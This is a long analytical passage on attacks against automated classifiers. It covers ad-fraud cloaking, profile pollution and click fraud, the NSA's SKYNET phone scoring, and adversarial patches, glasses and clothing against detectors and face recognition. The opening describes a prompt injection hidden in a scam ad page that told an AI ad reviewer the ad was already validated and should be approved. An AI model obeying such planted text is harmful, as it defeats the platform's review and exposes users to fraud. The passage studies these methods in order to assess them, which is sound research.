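The hidden instruction in the earlier example is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in a page for a language model to follow. The model may mistake it for an instruction from the platform, because the platform's instructions are also text. The attacker doesn't need to access the model's parameters or calculate anything, and only has to guess that a language model will read the page.

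In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page with text hidden from visitors and meant to get its advertisement past an AI reviewer. Unit 42 published a fuller account in March 2026. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and made-up customer comments. The hidden text included a claim that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement and an instruction to approve it. Unit 42 counted 24 such attempts on an example page.

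Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an ad reviewer in use, although a heading in the fuller account suggests that this one worked by calling it the first real-world "AI ad review bypass". Unit 42 rates attempts to get past AI moderation as high severity, but it bases its ratings on what attackers intended, because defenders have little information about which attempts succeed.

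The case is still useful evidence because, according to Unit 42, earlier examples outside the laboratory were mostly minor, such as job applicants hiding praise for themselves in a CV. Here, someone selling a fraudulent product thought a language model might be reviewing the page and tried to give it orders. The 24 attempts suggest that the author did not know which would work, if any.

The ad might be rejected even if the model follows the instructions on the landing page, because Google also considers the account's age and the campaign's pattern, which that text can't change. The attempt is also risky. An honest shop has no reason to give instructions to an ad reviewer, so if the platform finds them, they are better evidence of bad intent than the sales pitch.

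### The right verdict on the wrong page

Prompt injection can only work if the reviewer reads the scammer's page. Page cloaking, the page swap described earlier, hides that page from the reviewer. Google's *A new way we're helping others track frauds and scams online* describes cloaked pages that imitate well-known sites and rush people into buying counterfeit or unrealistic products.

Scammers can buy cloaking as a service. TechRadar's *This new cybercrime platform lets hackers run malicious Google Ads* describes one such service, 1Campaign, which the security company Varonis found had been on sale for three years. 1Campaign shows the scam to likely victims and a blank page to ad reviewers and security scanners. In Varonis's account, *1Campaign*, Kelley (2026) says the service keeps malicious pages, including "crypto drainers" that empty cryptocurrency wallets, online longer.

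1Campaign gives every visitor a score from 0 to 100 and withholds the scam from those who look like reviewers. The scammer is therefore using a classifier too, and it makes the same two kinds of error. Showing the scam to a reviewer may lead the platform to suspend the account, which is much worse for the scammer than losing one sale by turning away a customer. A sensible scammer would therefore turn away anyone who might be a reviewer, so an ordinary person who clicks on the ad to check it may also see nothing wrong.

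A blank page could arouse suspicion, since few honest businesses pay to send people to one. Some scammers use a convincing decoy instead. In December 2024, Dark Reading's *Malvertisers Fool Google With AI-Generated Decoy Content* reported that the security company Malwarebytes had found AI-written decoy sites behind Google search ads, including an elaborate one with a Star Wars theme. Another impersonated the security firm Securitas and showed AI-generated pictures of its supposed executives. Jerome Segura of Malwarebytes thought a person might find such pages funny but a computer would probably approve them.

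The classifier would correctly label the page it was shown. Training it to detect decoy pages as well as scams might not help, because a good decoy may contain no sign of deception, so the platform has to find out what customers see.

Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* listed cloaking among scammers' current methods in November 2025. Consultants whom Meta hired to study its Chinese business reported that technology firms in China sold tools for disguising fraudulent ads as innocent ones. Neither account includes an estimate of what share of scam advertising depends on cloaking.

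### Deceptive ads in Google's public archive

Cloaking hides the landing page, but the reviewer still sees the advertisement. Google still runs some ads that make fraudulent claims in their own text. Researchers at New York University and Radboud University in the Netherlands documented thousands of them in 2026, in the outside check of 188,000 advertisements mentioned earlier. Their paper is titled *AdLens: Efficient Detection of Deceptive Software Ads*, according to Spider's Web's *Przepuścił 100 mln fałszywych reklam. Tak Google pomagał oszustom straszyć internautów* (2026).

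AdLens is a program that searches Google's public archive of advertisements. Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google's transparency tool, even after they're reported* (2026) explains that the program first uses a computationally light similarity search to find suspect ads, then uses a panel of openly available language models to assess them. It identified 238 ads that used false warnings to frighten people, 3,346 that made false claims about software and 258 that concealed the advertiser or what was being advertised. Together they make up about 2% of the collection.

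Users in Europe saw these ads more than 100 million times, though that figure does not measure the number of victims. One ad in Polish, which appeared about 1.1 million times, claimed to have found 178 viruses on the user's phone. Another, which offered to locate anyone from their phone number, ran for more than two years and appeared 14.5 million times.

*Thousands of Deceptive Ads Evade Google's Safeguards, Study Finds* (2026), an announcement from NYU Tandon, gives little support for the idea that advertisers outwitted Google's classifiers, though its title could suggest it. An ad that claims to have counted the viruses on a stranger's phone makes little effort to hide its deception, and open models found such ads using the same text and pictures that Google had. Running the language models was also cheap, taking less than 12 hours on a graphics processor rented for $1.57 an hour. If Google's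 classifiers missed these ads, they made ordinary false negatives, which advertisers can get without crafting inputs to mislead them.

Google's classifiers may not have missed these ads. Researchers working from a public archive can't see the scores that Google gave the ads or the threshold it applied, but they could see how it responded to complaints. According to Sada El-Balad's *إعلان واحد يخدع الملايين لعامين.. دراسة تكشف الوجه الخفي لإعلانات جوجل*, they reported 24 ads, and Google decided that 15 did not violate its policies and removed six. Help Net Security adds that Google left some ads running after agreeing that they broke the rules, and that it told the researchers it could not review one scareware ad that was still visible in the archive and still being shown.

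Google may have rejected the 15 complaints because its policies are narrower than the researchers' idea of deception, because its reviewers were wrong, or because AdLens had flagged acceptable ads. Twenty-four reports are too few to justify applying the proportions to the other 3,800. The ads that stayed up after Google had accepted the complaint are failures of enforcement, because no classifier's mistake can explain them.

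In the clearest example, security services had connected a website to TamperedChef, a campaign to spread malicious software. The researchers reported one ad that led to the site, and Google took it down, but another 41 ads leading there kept running. Google may have approved all 42 because cloaking showed its reviewers a harmless version of the site, but cloaking can't explain why the 41 stayed up after Google removed the first. Ritik Roongta, one of the researchers, wants Google to block web addresses instead of individual ads, though he concedes that scammers change addresses often and that a blocklist would need constant updating.

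The 258 concealed ads come closest to crafted inputs. Some were little more than a button marked "Continue" or a QR code, and one in French appeared 1.6 million times without indicating who had placed it or what it was for. Such an ad gives a classifier almost nothing to score. Its maker may have intended this, or may have found that people press buttons out of curiosity.

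## Feeding false behaviour to profiling and fraud classifiers

When somebody presses a "Continue" button, the click goes into a record of that person's behaviour. Advertising companies score these records to choose ads and detect fraud, and intelligence agencies score phone records to decide whom to investigate. Both observe a device, such as a browser, phone or SIM card, and treat its activity as a person's conduct. Somebody who wants a wrong score can exploit that assumption, sometimes without falsifying any records.

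### A traffic jam made of phones

According to the Japan Media Arts Festival's *Google Maps Hacks*, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert could turn an uncongested street from green to red on Google Maps, and send drivers another way, just by moving 99 second-hand smartphones around in a handcart. Google estimates traffic from the number of phones on a street and their speed, as NDTV explains, so a large group of slow phones looks like a queue of cars.

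Google does not publish the exact rule, but a hypothetical one shows how the trick works. Suppose Maps marks a street red when it detects at least 20 phones with an average speed below 10 km/h. A single pedestrian has no effect. If Weckert's 99 phones move at 4 km/h while ten cars pass at 40 km/h, the average is 7.3 km/h and the street turns red. It would take 20 cars to bring the average back up to 10 km/h, but Maps is now sending drivers to other streets, so fewer cars pass to correct the error.

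Weckert could see on the map whether his trick was working, feedback that a person walking past a police camera doesn't get. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) reports that every phone had its own SIM card and was running navigation, and that no jam appeared if the cart stopped. Google's software may have classified stationary phones as parked cars or people indoors. While the cart was moving, the phones reported accurate positions and speeds, and the software's only error was counting each phone as a vehicle. Google could ignore phones that move together, but that would also exclude most bus passengers.

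### Writing to somebody else's profile

Weckert had to bring his own phones, but in advertising an attacker can use the victim's browser. *Your Online Interests* (Meng, Xing and colleagues, 2014) describes how an ad exchange, a marketplace that auctions advertising space, builds a profile of a web user. Website owners add the exchange's tracking code to their pages. When a page opens, the code sends the exchange the page's address and an identifier from a cookie, a small file stored in the browser. The exchange uses the pages a person visits to assign interests such as cars or health. In behavioural targeting, advertisers bid to reach people with those interests. In re-marketing, an advertiser shows ads to people who have visited its own site, for example to offer a discount to someone who asked for an insurance quote and left.

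Any web page can make a browser fetch material from other sites without the user seeing it. If the browser also sends those sites their cookies, the sites may record a visit or a search that the user never made. Exploiting this weakness is known as cross-site request forgery.

In *Take This Personally* (2013), Xing, Meng and colleagues used it to change what YouTube, Google search and Amazon recommended. On YouTube, for example, they made an account appear to have watched videos that YouTube associated with the channel they wanted to promote. The table shows how often the method worked on accounts or browsers without a history, and how well it carried over to real users.

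| Service | What counted as success | Result without a history | Result with real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | A promoted video appeared among the suggestions | All 100 channels | 14 of 22 volunteers |
| Google search, using recent queries | A first-page result moved up | 44% | 97% of attacks that had worked still did |
| Google search, using long-term history | A first-page result moved up and stayed up for 20 searches | 17% | 78% of attacks that had worked still did |
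| Amazon, best-selling products | The product appeared among the recommendations | About 78% | Not tested, because only recent activity mattered |

A long history gave YouTube users some protection, but one volunteer who had watched about 3,500 videos still saw the promoted videos almost 80% of the time. On Google, the effect of recent queries lasted at most four searches or ten minutes. Changes to the long-term history lasted longer but were harder to make. Xing and colleagues tried 25 random sets of search terms for each web page and counted a success if any set worked, so an attacker with one try would have had a success rate below 17%. Web pages that started on the second or third page of results reached the first page less than 1% of the time.

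Meng and colleagues then asked whether a website owner could make money this way. Advertisers pay more for some visitors than for others, so a dishonest owner could make a page secretly load health or business sites and collect higher bids on the visitor's next page. They tested this on DoubleClick, Google's ad exchange, using a week of browsing records from 619 people who had agreed to share them. Automated browsers replayed each person's visits in several simultaneous copies from the same internet address. Only some copies also loaded the polluting sites, so any consistent difference in the ads was probably due to the pollution.

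Re-marketing was easy to exploit. After one visit to an advertiser's site, that advertiser supplied 56% of the ads on average, compared with 2% in the unpolluted copies. Visits to three advertisers' sites raised the share to 80%. Behavioural targeting changed less, because the exchange weighed the false visits against everything else in the profile. The share of ads from the chosen category rose by at most 12 percentage points. For health, it rose from 23% to 31%.

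On 19 popular websites, the two methods together raised estimated advertising revenue by 34% on average. Behavioural pollution alone raised it by only 2%. The combined effect varied by site, from almost no change to more than double the revenue. Meng and colleagues suspected that one of the sites with little change accepted only car-related ads. They calculated revenue from Google's published index of average prices by category, so the figures do not reflect actual payments or what any advertiser bid for these users.

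### What changed after 2014

These attacks depended on browsers sending one site's cookies when another site triggered the request. Safari and Firefox now block or isolate most of these third-party cookies, so a hidden request usually reaches the ad exchange without the identifier that would link it to the victim. Google planned to remove them from Chrome too but had dropped the plan by 2025. The success rates from 2013 and 2014 were therefore measured under older web conditions, although third-party cookies are still in use.

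Attackers can also use other identifiers. Ad networks try to recognise one person on several devices, so that a pair of shoes viewed on a laptop can reappear in an ad on a phone. *Cart-ology* (Oh, Kanich and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who knew only somebody's email address could make an ad network treat the two of them as the same person. The attacker then received ads meant for the victim, which could reveal the products or specific hotels the victim had looked at. The attacker could also choose ads for the victim to see. Criteo, one of the largest ad networks, acknowledged the problem. Blocking hidden requests in the victim's browser would not be enough to prevent this, because the attacker can use a different browser.

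An attacker may not need a victim's profile to waste an advertiser's money. In *AdBudgetKiller*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2018) built false browsing profiles that attracted a chosen company's ads, so that the company would pay for ads nobody saw. They worked out the targeting strategies of 87% of the 291 advertisers they studied. In limited attacks on their own test advertiser and three real ones, they collected 40,958 ads and used up as much as $155.89 of ad spending in an hour. That amount would be trivial for a large company but might use up a small shop's daily budget.

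### Users who spoil their own profiles

Some people put false data into their own profiles on purpose. AdNauseam, a browser extension by Daniel Howe, Helen Nissenbaum and Mushon Zer-Aviv, hides ads from the user while clicking on them in the background. Howe and Nissenbaum defend this as obfuscation, the practice of hiding real behaviour among false behaviour. They argue that most people can't stop companies from tracking them, so they are entitled to make the records less useful. Degeling and Herrmann (2016) give some support to the complaint about tracking in *Your Interests According to Google*, where they wrote that many users see profiling as an infringement of their privacy and that services didn't tell people what effects their profiles had.

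The objection to AdNauseam's automatic ad clicks is that they are click fraud. An advertiser who pays for each click may be charged for a visit from someone who never saw the ad, and may be a small business that has done nothing to the user. AdNauseam's defenders can answer that the user, unlike a dishonest website owner, makes no money from the clicks. That is a good reason to judge the user less harshly, but the advertiser still loses the same amount. Google removed AdNauseam from its Chrome store in 2017.

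The benefit and the harm both depend on what Google does with the clicks. If Google recognises them as automatic and discards them, the advertiser pays nothing, but the user gets no protection. If Google counts them, they may confuse the user's profile, but the advertiser pays for them. Google could in principle charge for clicks that it left out of the profile. The advertiser would then pay without the user being protected, and only Google and the websites that share the revenue would benefit.

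Clicking may also confuse a profile less than it seems to, because the extension can click only on ads that an exchange has already chosen for that user. In the test by Meng and colleagues, 23% of the ads shown to unpolluted profiles were about health, so if software had clicked on every ad, 23% of its clicks would also have been on health ads. Clicking on every ad hides which ones the user liked, but not the browsing that led the exchange to choose them. A fair test would copy Meng and colleagues' design by running identical browsing histories with and without the extension, then comparing the ads that follow and the advertisers' bills.

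### Telling customers from programs

Click-fraud classifiers try to find visits that no interested person made, and one sign they can look for is speed. Xing and colleagues found that a browser could send Google about 50 searches a minute before it looked like a program copying the results. A speed rule like that misses programs that run at a human pace.

Meng and colleagues went further by replaying the visits of real people. To check their software, they also paid for an advertising campaign and sent it automated traffic. The number of ads their software recorded closely matched the number Google reported to them as advertisers, so Google apparently counted most of these false views, though it might have corrected the bill later. The researchers wanted to measure ads, not to test Google's fraud detection, so this is weak evidence about how well that detection worked.

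ViceROI, a detector that Meng and colleagues recommend, compares a website's revenue per user with that of honest websites instead of examining individual visits. Suppose honest sites earn $2.00 per thousand users on average, with a standard deviation of $0.40, and the detector flags any site more than three standard deviations above the average, or $3.20. It would catch an average site that doubled its revenue to $4.00 with false clicks, but not one that raised its revenue by 34%, to $2.68, through profile pollution. Meng and colleagues expected their attack to be hard to detect because the site's owner can choose how much to take, but they didn't test it against ViceROI. Even if the attack evaded detection, the threshold would limit how much the owner could steal.

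As with scam ads, nobody can count the click fraud that every detector misses, so any total is uncertain. Meng and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Dave, Guha and Zhang, who ran a controlled experiment and attributed 10% to 25% of clicks to click spam. An advertiser charged for every click would have paid 11% to 33% more for each real click than the price per click. The estimate is too old to describe today's market.

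### From advertising records to intelligence files

Governments buy some of the data that advertising produces. In January 2022, a panel of advisers reported on these purchases to the US Director of National Intelligence, whose office (ODNI) coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. ODNI declassified the report in June 2023. Pompilio (2023), in *ODNI Report Reveals ‘Significant’ Privacy Concerns for U.S. Citizens*, writes that the agencies were collecting a "significant amount" of commercial information and that its wide availability created counterintelligence risks. Baumohl (2023), in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, adds that the information included location data, and that the agencies as a whole did not know how much they were collecting or what they were doing with it.

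ODNI has since adopted a framework for these purchases. It sets common minimum rules and lets each agency adapt them to its work, as described in ODNI's *Commercially Available Information*. ODNI (2024) explained that pieces of data may seem harmless separately but can reveal a great deal when an agency combines and analyses them.

The published concerns are mostly about what true data reveals, but it is reasonable to infer that false behaviour also reaches intelligence files. If a hidden request adds a visit to somebody's advertising record and a data broker sells that record, the buyer gets the false visit too. The buyer is less likely than the ad exchange to notice the error, because it did not see how the request was made. An agency that doesn't know which data it holds would struggle to find and remove the false visit. The harm depends on whether analysts treat the record as a lead to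 check or as evidence.

### SKYNET and the phones of Pakistan

The best public information about an intelligence classifier that scores behaviour comes from slides leaked by Edward Snowden. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces a presentation from June 2012 in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) described its search for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. The agency had records for about 55 million phones or SIM cards, including where they had been and how their owners used them. It looked for patterns of movement and use like those of known couriers.

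The best results came from a random forest, an older method than deep learning. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a phone has connected to more than a certain number of masts. The trees' combined votes give the phone a score. Small changes in behaviour often leave that score unchanged because they don't alter the result of any test. The score therefore has no smooth gradient to follow, but a person can still evade the classifier by changing a habit it depends on.

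The NSA had only seven known couriers to learn from. It left out one at a time, trained the classifier on the others and checked how highly the omitted courier scored against 100,000 phones chosen at random. With the threshold set so that the classifier missed half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. After the NSA added more examples to the training data, this fell to 0.008%.

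Across 55 million phones, those rates would mean 99,000 and 4,400 false positives. If there had been 100 couriers among the users (an invented number), the better classifier would have found 50, and only about 1% of the phones it flagged would have been couriers' phones. This is the base-rate problem again. However, the slides describe looking at the highest scores, and don't mention the NSA acting on everyone above the threshold. Of the top 500 phones, 21 were already under surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The scores therefore carried some information, but surveillance doesn't prove that someone was a courier, and the slides don't identify most of the other 479 users.

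Both error rates are also less certain than they look. With only seven couriers, each one changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points. The 0.008% is only eight of the 100,000 random phones, and it isn't clear from the slides whether the NSA kept those phones out of the training data. If it didn't, the classifier may have learned to recognise them individually, and the false positive rate would be too low. The additional training examples came from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", and the NSA kept only the phones with "interesting" travel patterns. The classifier may therefore have learned how analysts already thought couriers travelled.

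According to the NSA's slides, the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, who was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as Privacy SOS notes. The slides list him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he has denied, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. They use him as an example without calling the result a mistake. But a reporter who interviews militants has to travel to many of the same places as their couriers, so if his denial is true, he is a false positive caused by his ordinary work.

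Some later coverage went beyond the documents. The Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* summarises a commentary arguing that many of the people the United States killed on the basis of phone records may have been innocent. That could be true, but the slides describe scores and travel patterns and don't connect any death to SKYNET. According to a second presentation published by The Intercept, a person would review the travel reports, but neither set of slides shows how carefully anyone did this.

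Separate evidence suggests that targets changed their behaviour. An anonymous former drone operator told The Intercept (2014) that some Taliban leaders took their SIM cards to meetings, mixed them in a bag and each left with a different one. They were trying to defeat the tracking of individual phones, and he did not mention SKYNET. But the same trick might disrupt a classifier that looks for repeated journeys. If ten men mixed their cards at random before each trip, a courier would have a 1 in 100 chance of carrying the same card on three trips in a row.

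But the second set of slides lists frequent changes of SIM card or handset as suspicious in themselves, along with often switching a phone off and using it only to receive calls. It also describes a search for phones that were in the same place at the same time. A courier who swaps cards to hide his route may therefore attract attention by doing so. To escape both searches, he would have to behave like an ordinary phone user, which is difficult for someone whose job is to carry messages between the same few places. The bag of SIM cards also passes the risk to others, because whoever leaves with a wanted man's card looks like him to anyone tracking it.

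## Hiding from cameras and face recognition

People can avoid phone tracking by leaving their phones at home, but cameras in public places can still record their faces and bodies. Researchers, artists and clothing companies have made patterns, glasses and garments to prevent camera systems from recognising people. Most of them tested their designs on a single program, whereas a surveillance system usually runs several in sequence before a person checks the results.

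### From a video frame to a name

A detector searches each frame of video for people and draws a box around every one it finds. A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame, so that the system treats a walking figure as one person. If the system also does face recognition, it looks for a face. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes the next steps. Software rotates and scales the face so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions, and a neural network converts it into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The system then measures how similar that vector is to others. A passport gate compares the traveller's vector with one from the passport, while a watch-list system compares a vector with those of a gallery of known people. An operator then looks at any match and decides whether to act on it.

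| Stage | What an attacker tries to cause | What may still give the person away |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a person | No box around the body | A later frame, a separate face detector, somebody watching the screen |
| Tracking across frames | A new identity number, or a swap with a passer-by | The recording, or a face match after the swap |
| Matching a face | A score below the threshold, or a higher score for someone else | A clearer frame, or another camera |
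| Review by an operator | A picture that looks like an ordinary poor match | Anything odd about the person's appearance |

The longer a person stays in view, the more likely the detector is to find him. Someone who takes 10 seconds to cross a camera's view appears in 250 frames at 25 frames a second. A pattern that hides him in 95% of frames leaves 12 or 13 in which he is detected. If the errors were independent, his chance of staying hidden in all 250 would be about 3 in a million. In practice they cluster, because neighbouring frames look alike, so the pattern may work for nine seconds and then fail for half a second when he turns. A system set to raise an alarm after one detection would catch him, but one set to wait for a full second of unbroken detections, to avoid false positives, would miss him.

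### A printed patch against person detection

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) attacked YOLOv2, a fast detector that gives each possible box one score for containing any object and another for each class, such as "person". They wanted a printed square patch, about 40 cm wide, that would hide anyone who held it in front of their body. They knew the detector's parameters, so they could optimise the patch on photographs of pedestrians, under random changes of size, angle and brightness. They also penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce.

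Thys and colleagues measured what share of the detector's original alarms remained after a patch was added to the picture. A square of random noise left 87%, so covering part of the body caused some misses by itself. A patch designed to lower only the "person" score left 78%, and the best one, designed to lower the object score, left 26%. Another, designed to lower both scores, came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector tended to label it as one. The team expected such a patch to transfer poorly to detectors that had not been trained to recognize teddy bears.

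All these figures come from edited photographs. The team also filmed people holding a printed patch and judged by eye that it worked quite well when held in the right place. The patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

A recent comparison suggests that the original success was narrow. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, reran the 2019 method by tiling its pattern over the clothes of computer-rendered people in many poses. Even when they crafted the pattern against Faster R-CNN, it hid only 2.7% of the people from that detector. It hid 48% from YOLOv8 and 0.12% from YOLOv9. The comparison may be unfair, because Thys and colleagues never meant their patch to be tiled, and Yan and colleagues had a rival method to promote. But people who walk, turn and bend are closer to what a street camera records than pedestrians with a square pasted on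 their chests.

Yan and colleagues designed a pattern to hide soldiers from drones and coloured it like military camouflage. When crafted against Faster R-CNN, it hid 93% of people from that detector and 56% from YOLOv9, which was not used in crafting it. When crafted against YOLOv8 instead, it hid 67% from YOLOv8 but only 14% from YOLOv9, so the choice of detector made a fourfold difference to how well the pattern worked against YOLOv9.

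### Spectacles that change who the wearer is

Mahmood Sharif and his colleagues attacked the matching stage in 2016. *Practical Inference-Time Attacks Against Machine-Learning Systems and a Defense Against Them* (Sharif, 2019) describes the work in full. The team first made faint changes to the whole face, which misled the network every time on image files. These changes averaged 1.7 brightness levels per pixel, while printing and scanning a picture altered its pixels by 22.9 levels on average, so the changes were unlikely to work in print. The team therefore used strong colours but confined them to a pair of spectacle frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image. They printed the pattern on glossy paper for 22 cents and stuck it to real frames.

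Sharif and two colleagues wore the frames in a room without exterior windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with neutral expressions. They attacked two networks whose parameters they knew, one that recognised 10 people and another that recognised 143. Both had been trained to recognise the three wearers. When the wearers tried to avoid recognition, the networks misidentified them in 80% to 100% of images. The lowest rate, 80%, was for Sharif, who needed larger frames to mislead the smaller network. He suspected that this network associated glasses with him, because he was the only one of its 10 people who wore them in the training photographs.

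Impersonating a chosen person was harder, especially once the team applied a threshold set so that the networks still accepted about 92% of genuine images.

| Wearer | Target | People the network knew | Images labelled as the target | Labelled as the target, above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 41 | Milla Jovovich | 10 | 88% | 48% |
| Woman, 24 | Sharif | 10 | 88% | 75% |
| Sharif, 24 | Clive Owen | 10 | 16% | 0% |
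| Man, 41 | John Malkovich | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 24 | Colin Powell | 143 | 16% | 0% |
| Sharif, 24 | Carson Daly | 143 | 100% | 100% |

The average success rate falls from 68% to 54% when a threshold allows the network to return no match. Two pairings always worked, and two others never worked with the threshold in place. An intruder who can impersonate only the few people allowed into a building might therefore have a disguise that always works or no working disguise at all.

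These results don't carry over directly to watch lists. The networks matched every face to one of a fixed set of people, so avoiding recognition meant making someone else score highest. Someone evading a watch list only has to score below the threshold for everyone on it, which may be easier. But that person doesn't have the model's parameters and can't stand still at a fixed distance from each camera.

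### What researchers now test

Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro reviewed this research in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (April 2026). They argue that fooling a detector in single visible-light frames is no longer enough to judge the risk. They also want to know whether an attack persists over time, works on visible and infrared cameras together, and uses something a person could plausibly wear. They describe five stages of testing: edited images, printed objects, changes of distance and camera, tracking, and combined visible and thermal cameras. Most papers cover the early stages, and far fewer cover all five.

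The later stages matter because a patch can damage many of the detector's boxes and still leave most tracked identities intact. A tracker predicts where each person will be in the next frame, then gives that person's identity number to the box that best fits the prediction. *PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that makes the detector draw a false box over the real one. The tracker may then give the person's number to the false box and treat the person as a newcomer. The researchers tested attacks on recorded video and scored each by comparing the identity switches it caused with the maximum possible. Their patch scored 46 to 80 on two standard sets of videos, while one of the 2019 kind disrupted detection but scored only 6 to 8.

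With patches printed on 50 cm boards, the attack worked at distances between 0.8 and 4.1 metres, and generally only when the board was within about 15 degrees of facing the camera. Many street cameras are farther away and point downward. Even a successful attack only disrupts automatic tracking, because the person stays visible in the recording and an operator can follow them by eye.

Most printed patterns don't work on infrared cameras because ink of any colour is about as warm as the cloth around it. Several of the same researchers designed a T-shirt to fool both infrared and visible-light cameras, described in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The shirt looks plain black until the wearer switches on battery-powered heating pads, which show up as warm shapes in infrared. Over 50 seconds, the heat turns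 the black dye transparent and uncovers a printed pattern. The design removed 38% to 54% of detections in one set of edited visible-light photographs, depending on the detector, and 80% to 89% in one infrared set. The paper also claims over 80% success in physical tests, but supports this with sample pictures instead of counts. The visible pattern worked at distances up to about 30 metres and angles within 35 degrees. The dye changes between 28 and 32°C, so hot weather might uncover the pattern before the wearer wants it.

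Clothing designed to fool person detectors in infrared images has had better results in physical tests. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes garments made with aerogel, a light insulating material. Their success rate fell only from 83% to 78% over five hours, in a test using 3,600 images of volunteers. In tests on image files, crafting the pattern against several detectors instead of one raised its success against YOLOv11 from 50% to 76%. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) examines how patch size affects software defences against adversarial patches, and reports that one outfit defeated several of these defences in physical tests.

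Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, tested a grey forehead patch against face-matching models. They designed it without gradients by adding random blobs and keeping whichever most reduced the similarity score from ArcFace, an openly available model. The search took 10,000 to 20,000 queries, or about half an hour at ten queries a second. Ten people then wore the patch and walked towards a camera in 60-second videos. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames. FaceNet, another open model that the team had not used in the search, misidentified them in 92% to 99%.

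FaceNet was easy to mislead, so its result is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. On image files, an unoptimised patch copied from a stranger's forehead misled FaceNet 68% of the time, compared with 86% for the crafted patch. Against ArcFace, the copied patch succeeded 6% of the time and the crafted patch 81%, so the crafting made most of the difference there. ArcFace could still identify wearers in many frames of a video. A 60-second video at 25 frames a second has 1,500 frames, and if the model gets 63% of them wrong, the wearer's own photograph is still the best match in about 550. A threshold would reject some of those matches, but an operator may need only one to identify the wearer.

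*Ghost Attack* (2026) places the pattern between the face and the camera using Pepper's Ghost, a theatrical trick that makes an image appear in the scene by reflection. The paper reports a high success rate against five open-source face recognition models, and says the attack also evades detectors for masks and other physical fakes, and for morphs, which are blends of two people's faces. The attacker has to keep the equipment in front of the lens, which might be possible at an unattended gate but is unlikely to be on a street.

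These experiments used models that researchers can download and run themselves. Years ago, Sharif also made preliminary attempts to impersonate people on Face++, a commercial service, without knowing how it worked internally. None of the recent experiments tested a working police system from camera to operator.

### Weckert's shirt

Simon Weckert, who faked the traffic jam with phones, designed a shirt covered in blurry green and pink shapes after police installed cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a Berlin underground station. They are the city's first police-run object recognition cameras, according to Koebler (2026) in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*. Police won't say which model they run, so Weckert installed a version of YOLO on his own camera. He started from a random pattern, rotated parts of it, changed the colours and checked after each change how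 confident the model was that it saw a person. He calls this gradient ascent, but the steps he describes sound more like the trial and error that fooled AlexNet.

When Koebler held the shirt in front of himself, the box marked "PERSON" disappeared from the screen, and when he moved it away, the box came back. Hackaday's *Wear Your Way Out Of AI Surveilance* says that the tests Weckert shows appear to work, but that he stands out badly to the human eye.

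Koebler's demonstration involved one man in front of a camera that Weckert had set up, running the kind of model Weckert had practised on. Weckert told Koebler that he can't be sure the shirt works at Kottbusser Tor, and he plans a new pattern for every new version of YOLO. He is probably right to, because Yan and colleagues' pattern for YOLOv8 did badly on YOLOv9.

The demonstration also provides almost no evidence about face recognition. The shirt leaves the face bare, and a system that searches for faces directly may not need to find the body first. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* conflates person detection with face recognition when it says that the right garment can make someone invisible to face recognition software. The same article quotes a warning from Digital Trends that a controlled test on one object-detection model can't prove a garment will defeat face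 recognition in public. Some products it describes do affect how the face appears, such as infrared-reflective gear that makes a bright light seem to shine on the face, but an operator would see the glare and could send somebody to look.

Attracting attention is a weakness of the shirts too. A Hackaday reader predicted that operators would train their cameras to look for the pattern. Another replied that this would produce troublesome false positives, just as a detector trained to find people in leafy camouflage suits would react to every bush. The prediction seems more convincing for a shirt on public sale, because few other things in a street carry that exact print, so a detector could learn it without raising many false alarms. But if thousands of people bought the shirt, an alarm would no longer single anyone out.

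### Cloaking photographs before they reach a gallery

Clothing has to work when a camera records it, but photo cloaking interferes earlier, when somebody builds the gallery, so it is a form of poisoning rather than evasion. Companies such as Clearview AI have filled galleries with photographs that people posted online. A user can alter each photograph before posting it. The changes are hard for people to see, but they make a face recognition model compute a feature vector unlike the user's real one. The company then stores the wrong vectors under the user's name, and when a camera later takes an ordinary picture of the user, nothing stored under that name resembles it.

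Researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a cloaking program, in 2020. They reported that it protected users at least 95% of the time, and every time against the commercial services they tested. In 2021 a team that included researchers from the University of Maryland released LowKey, and reported that it cut the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's face recognition services to below 1%. Both results are at least five years old, and the services may have changed their models since.

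Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, objected that the user has to choose the alteration, or cloak, before publishing the photograph, while the company can keep the photograph and wait for better models. Suppose each new generation of models has a 20% chance of recognising a face despite a given cloak. The chance that the cloak still works after five generations is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and when it fails, it fails for every old photograph that uses it. The user can apply a better cloak to future photographs but can't change the copies the company already has.

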